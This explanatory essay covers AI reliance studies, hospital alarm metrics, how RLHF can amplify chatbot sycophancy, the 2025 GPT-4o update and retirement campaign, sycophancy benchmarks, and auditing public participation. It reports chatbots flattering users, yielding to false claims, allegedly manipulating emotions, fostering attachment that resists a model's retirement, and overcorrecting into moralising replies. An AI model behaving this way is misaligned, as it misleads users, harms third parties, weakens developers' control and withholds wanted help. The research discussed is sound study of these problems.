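Developers often hope that people will catch more of an AI system's mistakes if it shows its reasoning. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI system gave them advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation,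 or all three.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| Without explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations made them follow right advice more often but had no measurable effect on how often they caught mistakes. Accuracy still rose by two or three percentage points in each case, because the system was usually right and people followed it more often, though the gain from separate verdicts could be chance. With a system that was usually wrong, the same screens could have lowered accuracy.

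The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed, though disagreement might have served as a warning. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, and they rejected wrong advice less often (25% of the time, down from 37.5%). But the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed, and both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what a conflict means, but they have not tested this.

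Participants in this experiment were right about 65% of the time even with the separate verdicts, so they would have done better by always following the AI. Rejecting good advice lowered their accuracy more than accepting bad advice did. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have focused less on under-reliance, although it can be just as harmful.

Other interventions have mixed results too. Earlier studies summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that explanations can raise people's reliance on language models and that expressing uncertainty can lower it. Either change helps only if people rely on the model more when it is right or less when it is wrong. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that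 it made appropriate reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so it is hard to say how experienced nurses would respond, and the hospital will have to test its screen on its own staff.

### A set of measures

The hospital should keep asking whether nurses like the alarm, but it needs at least five other measures as well.

| Measure | How the hospital could get it | A result that should worry it |
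|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | Nurses judge past cases before and after seeing the alarm's advice | They follow most of the wrong advice |
| Outcomes | Compare the time from a patient's first signs of trouble to a doctor's arrival, with and without the alarm | Nurses say that help comes sooner, but the times haven't changed |
| Harm to non-users | Count missed emergencies for each group of patients, and ask patients and relatives what went wrong | One group does worse while the average improves |
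| Reasons for refusal | Nurses give a short reason when they override the alarm, and someone checks what happened to the patient | The nurses were often right |
| Design changes | List the faults people reported, which ones the hospital confirmed and what the vendor changed | Confirmed faults are still there months later |

The hospital shouldn't combine these measures into a single score, because high nurse satisfaction would then offset patient deaths. It should set a limit for each measure before the launch, as it did for the conditions in its purpose statement.

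Harm to non-users should be measured as a share of the non-users exposed to the system. Samaritans Radar had about 3,000 subscribers and may have scanned more than a million accounts, so a problem affecting one in a thousand of the people scanned could have hurt a thousand people without affecting any subscribers. For the alarm, the hospital should divide missed emergencies by the number of emergencies in each group of patients, rather than by the number of nurses or alerts.

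A badly designed form can distort people's reasons for refusal. If a menu lists "alarm too sensitive" first, tired nurses will pick it. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) used better questions in their survey, reported in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*. They asked 197 people whether a particular use of AI should be developed and, separately, whether they themselves would use it. Participants then explained their answers in their own words and named a condition that would change their minds.

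That last question would help the hospital a great deal. A nurse who writes "I'd use it if it worked for patients on the heart drug" has described a fault that the vendor can fix. A nurse who writes "nothing would change my mind, a person should do this" is objecting on principle. No improvement in accuracy will satisfy that nurse, so the objection should go to whoever decides whether the ward should have an alarm at all. Mun and colleagues found that people appealed to rules of this kind more often when they rejected a use of AI than when they accepted it.

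### When low acceptance is a warning

People reject systems for many reasons unrelated to safety. They may not need the system, as Mathur and colleagues point out, or they may have had a bad experience with the vendor's last product. They may also hold machines to a higher standard than they hold people. Earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had watched it outperform a human. So if the nurses use the alarm less after the first month, they may have found a fault, or they may have lost trust in it after one mistake, even though they would have made ten without it.

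The best way to tell is to check the rejections against what happened. If the alarm's recommendations are right 90% of the time and nurses reject them at random, about 10% of the rejections will be justified. In the earlier example, 20 of the 65 rejections with design A were justified (31%), and 70 of the 142 with design B (49%). In both cases the staff had information that the system lacked. The hospital should find out what that information was, because the vendor may be able to add it to the system.

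Refusals deserve urgent attention when they come mainly from people who know a particular danger or would suffer from it. Suppose nurses reject 10% of the alarm's recommendations across the hospital but 40% on the heart ward. The hospital-wide figure would look acceptable because the heart ward is small. Before blaming the difference on stubbornness and scheduling training, a manager should have someone read the records of the patients involved in the ward's rejections, and keep the old alarms running there until that is done.

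Very high acceptance can also be a warning. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and staff follow 990, they follow at least 90 wrong ones, even if all ten refusals are justified. The hospital can calculate this from the usage log and the alarm's error rate, without asking the nurses.

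## When user approval becomes a training target

Chatbot developers use people's ratings to change the product, whereas a hospital that misreads an alarm's usage log still has the same alarm. If people rate flattering answers highly, training on those ratings can make a chatbot more flattering, which may raise its ratings further. Sycophancy is researchers' term for an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

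### How ratings change a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. The developer then collects ratings from raters, who choose the better of two answers to the same question, or from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The developer uses these ratings to fit a reward model, which scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. Finally, the chatbot produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

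Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his heart drug because he feels fine. One possible answer praises him for listening to his body, and another tells him to ring his doctor today. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the most common kind of reward model will set the gap between the two scores at

ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405

Developers also penalise the chatbot for departing from the original model, to keep it from producing nonsense that scores well. In an idealised version of this training, the odds of the agreeable answer grow by a factor of e^(gap ÷ penalty). With a penalty of 0.2, that factor is e^(0.405 ÷ 0.2), or about 7.6. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the chatbot will give the agreeable one about 88% of the time after training (7.6 ÷ 8.6).

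With a penalty of 1, the share would be 60%, the same as among the raters, but with a penalty of 0.1 it would be 98%. So a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot, depending on the penalty the developer chooses.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. Training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if its agreeable answers tend to score higher than its corrections, with the highest scores counting most. By the same arithmetic, if raters prefer the correction 60% of the time, training cuts the agreeable answer's share to 12%. Agreeable answers also stay rare if the original model almost never gives them. A share of 1 in 1,000 would rise only to about 8 in 1,000.

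Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without making the model more sycophantic. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer in each of nine pairs, but in a tenth pair that answer is so dangerous that 99% choose the correction. If the reward gap between the answers in each pair equals the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeable one, the average gap is (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) ÷ 10, or about −0.09, so light training would make agreement slightly less likely. Heavier training could reverse this if a few agreeable answers scored extremely well.

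Shapira and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in practice, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Most of the questions were factual and had known answers, so the results are weaker evidence about advice on a marriage.

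### Do people prefer flattery?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three large collections of human ratings. Most often, the preferred answer and the rejected one were equally agreeable. When they differed, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. The 60% in the example is therefore realistic, but these figures include many cases in which the user was right and the answer should have agreed.

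The collections differed more when users made false moral or personal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public rate answers to their own questions, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which uses recruited raters in five countries, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more likely to reward agreement when they wrote the question themselves. But the collections also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly. The conjecture matters because a thumbs-up button always collects ratings from the person who asked the question.

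Ratings may also get more blame for sycophancy than they deserve. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterwards. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. They conclude that developers' choice of earlier training material matters more than users' preferences.

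This is good evidence that removing the ratings wouldn't remove the flattery, but it is weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because their developers can also train on millions of users' clicks. Such clicks at OpenAI seem to have contributed to the best-known case of chatbot flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why the update made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

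Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its Model Spec already discouraged it, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

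The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

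OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment showing how the model would have behaved without the thumbs-up signal. Its account of the launch decision is more convincing, since a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored. The user test measured acceptance, and the only evidence of a problem came from a few people who couldn't yet say what the problem was. The obvious next step was to delay the launch and find out what had bothered them.

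OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and list their known limitations. These promises address the decision that failed, but OpenAI's own staff would still decide whether a doubt was serious enough to stop a launch.

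### What flattery does to people

The GPT-4o update was extreme enough for users to notice within days. Milder flattery is harder to spot and may still affect people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

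The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares people who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

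| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

For real conflicts, these changes were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. In messages to the other person, half of the participants who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read criticism.

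Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. A developer that trained its chatbot on these ratings would therefore move it towards the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

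Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a neutral condition weakens their design. They left it out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery and how much from criticism, which may have made the group that received it unusually contrite. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between a flattering chatbot and a candid one. The study measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and a longer study would be needed to find out whether they lost friends.

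Researchers have also made broader criticisms of how sycophancy is measured. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five different approaches, and none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues object to counting all agreement as sycophancy, since a chatbot should agree with users who are right. Cheng and colleagues concede that endorsing people's plans may do no harm in ordinary advice. Their Reddit cases are less open to this objection, though the forum's verdicts reflect the norms of its users.

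### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 also had a warm style, and many users were fond of it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning." Other users complained that the new model contradicted itself. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

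The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said feedback from GPT-4o's fans had shaped newer models, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Business customers kept limited access until April, and outside developers can use GPT-4o in their own products until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

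*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese news outlet 量子位, reports that a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October. In February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's office with hundreds of paper cranes. Campaigners dispute the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 by default and free users could not choose GPT-4o. They have a point, since the figure measures use under those conditions rather than how many people wanted the model. Even at face value, 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people.

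Users opposed GPT-4o's retirement for different reasons. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a user who had named the chatbot Rui said that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Some autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that campaigners also appealed to users' rights, including the right to proper notice. OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice, which even someone who agreed with retiring the model could think was too short for people who depended on it.

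There are also serious safety concerns. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself.

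That warning deserves attention, but a developer could use it to dismiss any protest, since the more people objected, the more dangerous the model would seem. Attachment also doesn't prove that a model flatters people. In November 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar distress over GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was replacing with GPT-6.2. One version of GPT-5.6 had just done better than three competitors in a test of sycophancy.

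### Protection or paternalism

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. OpenAI's announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o cited low use and better alternatives, not users' own good. A clearer case of paternalism came in September 2025, when users noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o. The head of ChatGPT said publicly that this was a safety measure. Many users were angry because they had found out for themselves, though some would have objected even if OpenAI had told them first.

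Chatbots often seem paternalistic when they are only answering honestly. A man who asks whether he was wrong to shout at his sister probably wants to know. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic replies as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they had not knowingly chosen flattery. A candid reply gives such people the honest assessment they thought they were getting.

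The sister also matters, as an affected non-user. If the chatbot persuades her brother that he has nothing to apologise for, it harms her as well as him, though she never rated an answer. Protecting her from his chatbot is no more paternalistic than stopping a navigation app from sending drivers through a playground.

The hard cases are adults who know that a chatbot flatters them, enjoy it and harm nobody else. A developer needs strong evidence of serious harm before it removes the flattery, and should first try something milder, such as keeping the chatbot's warm tone without having it endorse what users say they did. Cheng and colleagues found that people's belief that they were right and their willingness to make amends depended on whether the reply took their side, while a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. But warmth and endorsement may be hard to separate in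 training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Overriding someone's wishes is easiest to justify when they are deluded or suicidal, because the danger is immediate and they may want something different next week. Even then, the developer should tell them when and why it switches them to another model, and someone who doesn't answer to the product team should review how often it does this.

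Developers can also overcorrect. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than its predecessor, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Such a reply could harm someone who has finally decided to leave a violent partner as much as flattery harms the man who shouted at his sister.

### How sycophantic current models are

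In *SPINE* (September 2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues tested how well models hold to a correct position when a user keeps disagreeing. Another AI model played a user who insisted on a false claim and had up to 25 turns to persuade the chatbot. Half of the 200 conversations with each model began with a question that assumed a false fact, and half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each chatbot ended up stating the false claim as true.

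| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Few real users argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights work, so these figures overstate how often people get such answers. The false-fact columns also include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

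The increase between 5 and 25 turns is more useful than the ranking. A five-turn test would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes, but a user who continued for 25 turns could change its position in one conversation out of five. According to the lawsuits, the harm also occurred in long conversations. Emotional appeals weakened models' positions more often than any other tactic, and people in distress make such appeals without meaning to manipulate the model.

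For models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed. Testing whether a model can produce the correct answer would therefore miss many of these failures.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (October 2026) compared how ten models responded to people describing conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8, were among the most. Many of the models validated people more in personal conflicts than in work conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in both studies, so its result is less likely to be a quirk of one test. Neither study covers models released since, such as GPT-6.2.

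Information about the user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about the user just before the user's message. Unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers invented the users and designed their messages to invite agreement, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use. But a company that tests its chatbot with memory switched off may be testing a less sycophantic product than the one people use.

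### Remedies

After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Suppose 85% of users like a flattering chatbot's advice on the day they get it and 60% are still glad of it a month later, while for a candid chatbot the figures are 75% and 70%. A developer that asked on the day would choose the flattering chatbot, but one that waited a month would choose the candid one. Even after a month, satisfaction is a poor measure, because people who have come to depend on a chatbot may be its happiest users. It would be better to ask whether users regret what they did or made progress towards a goal they had set themselves. Many people won't reply, and those whom the advice hurt most may be the least likely to.

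In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to train on such delayed outcomes. They propose that every provider offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users who chose this mode could ask the chatbot to carry out a task, think it through with them or challenge them like a coach. The chatbot would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This avoids most of the paternalism, but users who are sure they are right have little reason to choose a coach. Training would also be difficult, as Anderson and colleagues recognise, because it is hard to tell from a result that arrives weeks later which of a hundred replies helped.

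Developers can also change the training. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest effective correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the heart drug example, that amount would be 0.405, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the agreeable answer at 50%. Training then no longer makes that answer more common, but a chatbot that tells half of such patients to trust their bodies is still dangerous. If Yang and colleagues are right about where most sycophancy comes from, developers also need to clean up the examples they use earlier in training.

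Replacing human raters with an AI judge isn't a reliable solution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and the instructions rewarded answers that "validate their views". They deliberately picked values likely to cause this. A small model trained with such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one trained with instructions that favoured the opposite values.

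Outside experts may notice problems that no test covers yet, but they need the power to delay a launch. OpenAI's testers had useful doubts in April 2025 but lacked that power. A written policy also needs enforcement. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should serve what people value, and that instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of this. This allows a chatbot to tell a user what he would rather not hear. But "ordinarily" leaves a lot to the model's judgement, which OpenAI's training determines.

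One way to compare these remedies is to ask whether each would have stopped the April 2025 update.

| Remedy | Would it have stopped the update? |
|---|---|
| Asking users a month later | Only if OpenAI had run a month's trial before the launch |
| Outside experts who can delay a launch | Quite possibly, if a vague doubt was enough for a delay |
| A sycophancy test that can block a launch | Probably, if it covered emotional validation as well as facts |
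| Subtracting points for unwarranted agreement | Perhaps, if software could reliably detect it |
| An optional well-being mode | Only for people who had chosen it |
| The Model Spec | No, because it already discouraged sycophancy |

A blocking test looks like the best place to start, because a developer can run it before anyone gets hurt and set the pass mark in advance. The test should use long conversations with the chatbot's memory switched on. A crisis charity that builds on someone else's model could run one itself by asking former callers, with support available, what they would have said during a crisis to make a chatbot agree that nobody would miss them. Staff could then type those lines into the chatbot, turn after turn, and refuse to launch it if it ever agrees.

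## Judging whether participation changed anything

A charity that decides not to launch a chatbot because former callers made it fail can show an outsider what those callers changed. Most projects are harder to judge. The organisation usually publishes its own account of the consultation, written by the staff who ran the meetings. Readers need to work out whether the project would have gone differently without the consultation.

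| Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What was still open when the meetings began? | The dates of the contract, the budget vote and the final design, next to the date of the first meeting | A claim of "early engagement" |
| Who was missing? | A list of everyone the system affects, with the number from each group who took part | Total attendance |
| What changed? | The design before and after, and the comment behind each change | "Feedback influenced the project" |
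| What did the organisation refuse, and why? | A decision log that includes refusals | "We listened to every view" |
| Could anyone have stopped the project? | A written rule naming who could stop it and on what grounds | A committee that only gives advice |
| Did participants hear the outcome? | Dated replies, and what several participants remember | A page on the organisation's website |

Dates are the best place to start because they are easy to check and hard to misrepresent. If a hospital signed the contract for its alarm in January and first met nurses in March, the nurses did not influence the purchase, though they may have influenced the settings.

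A change that follows a meeting may have another cause, such as the vendor's existing plans, so the auditor should ask for the vendor's list of planned features from before the meeting. A team that changed nothing may still have listened, if it tested people's warnings and found them mistaken. Counting changes would also reward a team for adopting many trivial suggestions, such as new colours.

Tracing individual comments is better. The auditor can draw 20 at random from the recordings or original notes and follow each one to a decision. If the organisation lost 15% of its comments, a sample of 20 would have only about a 4% chance of missing all the lost ones (0.85^20). But a random sample can easily miss the most important comment, so she should also trace every comment that mentions a danger or asks the organisation to stop. Participants can help by sending the organisers a short same-day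 email summarising their comments, which creates a dated record that the organisation didn't write.

In *From inclusion to illusion*, Corsi, Melis and colleagues group similar questions under power, goals, actors and arenas (the settings in which people meet). They also ask whether the meetings had a mediator to balance participation. This is worth checking because a confident manager can silence others without formal power to do so. They have not yet tested their questions on real projects.

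### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means presenting a project as participatory when participants had little or no influence on it. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn researchers against it and distinguish three things that can pass for participation.

Participation as work is labour that makes an AI system function, often without the workers' knowledge or consent. Web users do it when they sort photographs to prove they are human. Nurses would do it if the alarm's vendor used their corrections to retrain its software. Sloane and colleagues want people to be able to refuse such work, and to be paid if they accept it. In participation as consultation, an organisation asks for views during a short project and makes the decisions itself. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides,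 such as a patients' panel that shares decisions about the alarm for as long as the ward uses it.

These categories help an auditor because participation-washing often means presenting one kind of participation as another. A vendor that trains its software on nurses' clicks and then announces that nurses "co-created" it is presenting work as partnership. Sloane and colleagues seem too pessimistic in doubting that companies can build genuinely just products. German works councils hold lasting power inside profit-making companies, though only over some questions and only for employees.

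Several signs of participation-washing are visible from outside:

- The first meeting took place after the organisation had signed the contract or settled the design.
- The report offers attendance as a result. Attendance shows how many people gave up an evening, and nothing about what they achieved.
- The report treats approval ratings as consent. Nurses who like a prototype have not agreed to its launch.
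- The participants were the people who were easiest to reach. Bondre observes that educated, tech-savvy people often dominate projects that claim to represent a wider community.
- Badly paid data labelling appears under "community engagement".
- Nobody in the report disagrees with anybody.

For a later project, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists feedback sessions with families, service providers, judges and several other groups, and states that "All input was incorporated into the development process." Nobody can check this, because the sentence doesn't identify any input. Parents and family court judges also very likely wanted some incompatible things, which could not all have been incorporated.

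None of these signs proves that participants lacked influence. A late meeting can still uncover a hazard, and an honest team may write bad reports. Van Geuns (2025) complains in *Beyond the Façade* that organisations count the stakeholders they consult but don't measure whether the input had any effect. A careless but well-meaning team could easily do the same.

### What official records leave out

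Even a careful auditor may misjudge the effect of participation if she relies on the organisation's records. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that official records filter out the objections that would most restrict an institution, even when its staff act in good faith. They call this the legibility trap.

An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it sets the categories for those records in tender documents and report templates before it meets anyone. The strongest objections, such as "this system should not exist", then fit none of the categories. For example, if a nurse objects to having an alarm at all, and the hospital's feedback form has boxes for usability, training and technical faults, someone will probably file the objection under "training".

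Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents: eight on a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven on police surveillance in Detroit and seven on surveillance law in Oakland, California. They noted whether each document includes community members' own words, how it describes their input, how the institution justifies its decisions and where the community's views appear. They also looked for claims people had made elsewhere that were missing from the official documents. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled their differences by discussion.

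Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to children, to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county counts six project-specific meetings and writes that community feedback "has influenced the project throughout its development", without explaining how. Pandey and Saxena conclude that "community" mostly meant professionals, and that the families the tool scores appear only as data. They found no official record of families' objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

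They also criticise the county's ethics review, whose two authors found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate tool. Someone who thinks the county should not score families at all has such an argument, but a review that compares tools by accuracy excludes it.

The county's documents support part of this account. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of its reports, includes an evaluation by the consultancy Hornby Zeller. The evaluators describe the meetings as informing outsiders of the county's "decision to implement" the technology, and one outsider told them that the presentation had not changed in two years. But they also list "consumer groups" among the attendees, so families may have had some representation, and they mention discussions about whether the tool would worsen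 racial or socioeconomic disparities. The official record therefore contains more criticism than Pandey and Saxena suggest, though the evaluators don't connect that criticism to any particular change in the design.

Staff had more visible influence. In the 2018 version, the county added details of the current allegation because call screeners had asked for them, and it dropped one of the tool's two predictions partly because of staff feedback. It also removed data on public benefits because, it said, the current data no longer matched the older records. An auditor who saw only the two versions could easily credit the community for that change, reading it as a concession to families worried about poverty.

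The evaluators handled staff doubts less well. Of 18 call screeners who answered a survey, 72% said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% saw one more often. The evaluators recommended that the county "increase user buy-in", which treats doubt as a problem with the staff. They should have asked the screeners which scores looked wrong. By 2019 the county had at least given workers a way to report such scores.

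### The vote in Detroit

Detroit's police have used facial recognition since 2017, alongside a camera network called Project Green Light. On 29 September 2020 the city council voted 6–3 to extend the software contract for two years. Metro Times reports that more than 30 people spoke about facial recognition at the meeting and that all but one opposed it. Tawana Petty, a local organiser, said the city had used it "against Black residents despite the fact that the technology is racially biased".

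Pandey and Saxena go too far when they argue that the council never engaged with her statement and instead treated it as one preference to weigh against crime victims' wish for more police tools. Their source for the debate is a short radio story, WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition* (2020). Metro Times quotes a councilwoman, Raquel Castañeda-López, who voted no because the technology was "fundamentally flawed and racially biased". Pandey and Saxena also write that the police obtained the original contract without council approval, but WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software* reports that the council approved the $1 million purchase in 2017.

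There is better evidence that residents had little influence on the vote. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit council approves contract to continue use of facial recognition software*, the council had postponed the vote to allow more community dialogue. It then approved the extension although almost all the speakers opposed it. Even a no vote would not have stopped the police from using the software, because the city said they could keep using it without upgrades. An auditor could have learned this by asking who had the power to stop the project, without reading any of the testimony.

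The campaign may have had more effect a year earlier, in 2019, when the city's police board barred officers from making an arrest based only on a facial recognition match and from using the technology to identify protesters. Comparing the July 2019 draft of that policy with the final version would show what changed that summer, but not who caused the changes.

In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena point out that the police can bypass these requirements in "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define. By then Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena consider it a harm in itself when institutions repeatedly collect testimony without answering it, because this wears down people's capacity for political action. That is plausible, but their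 evidence is mostly Petty's statement.

### Why Oakland partly escaped

Oakland created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents campaigned against a surveillance centre. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the commission reviews new surveillance technology before the city council votes on it. The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe.

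Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial escape to four conditions. The power to refuse was in the law before any consultation began. The commission was independent of the police. The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove that it was harmful. The city had to review the technology's use every year. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

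Later events showed that the commission could only advise the elected politicians, who held the power to refuse. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 to reject a contract with Flock Safety for cameras and licence plate readers (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025). In November more than 100 people signed up to speak to a council committee, most of them against the contract, and the committee deadlocked 2–2 (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract*, 2025). But in December the full council approved the plan 7–1 (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025).

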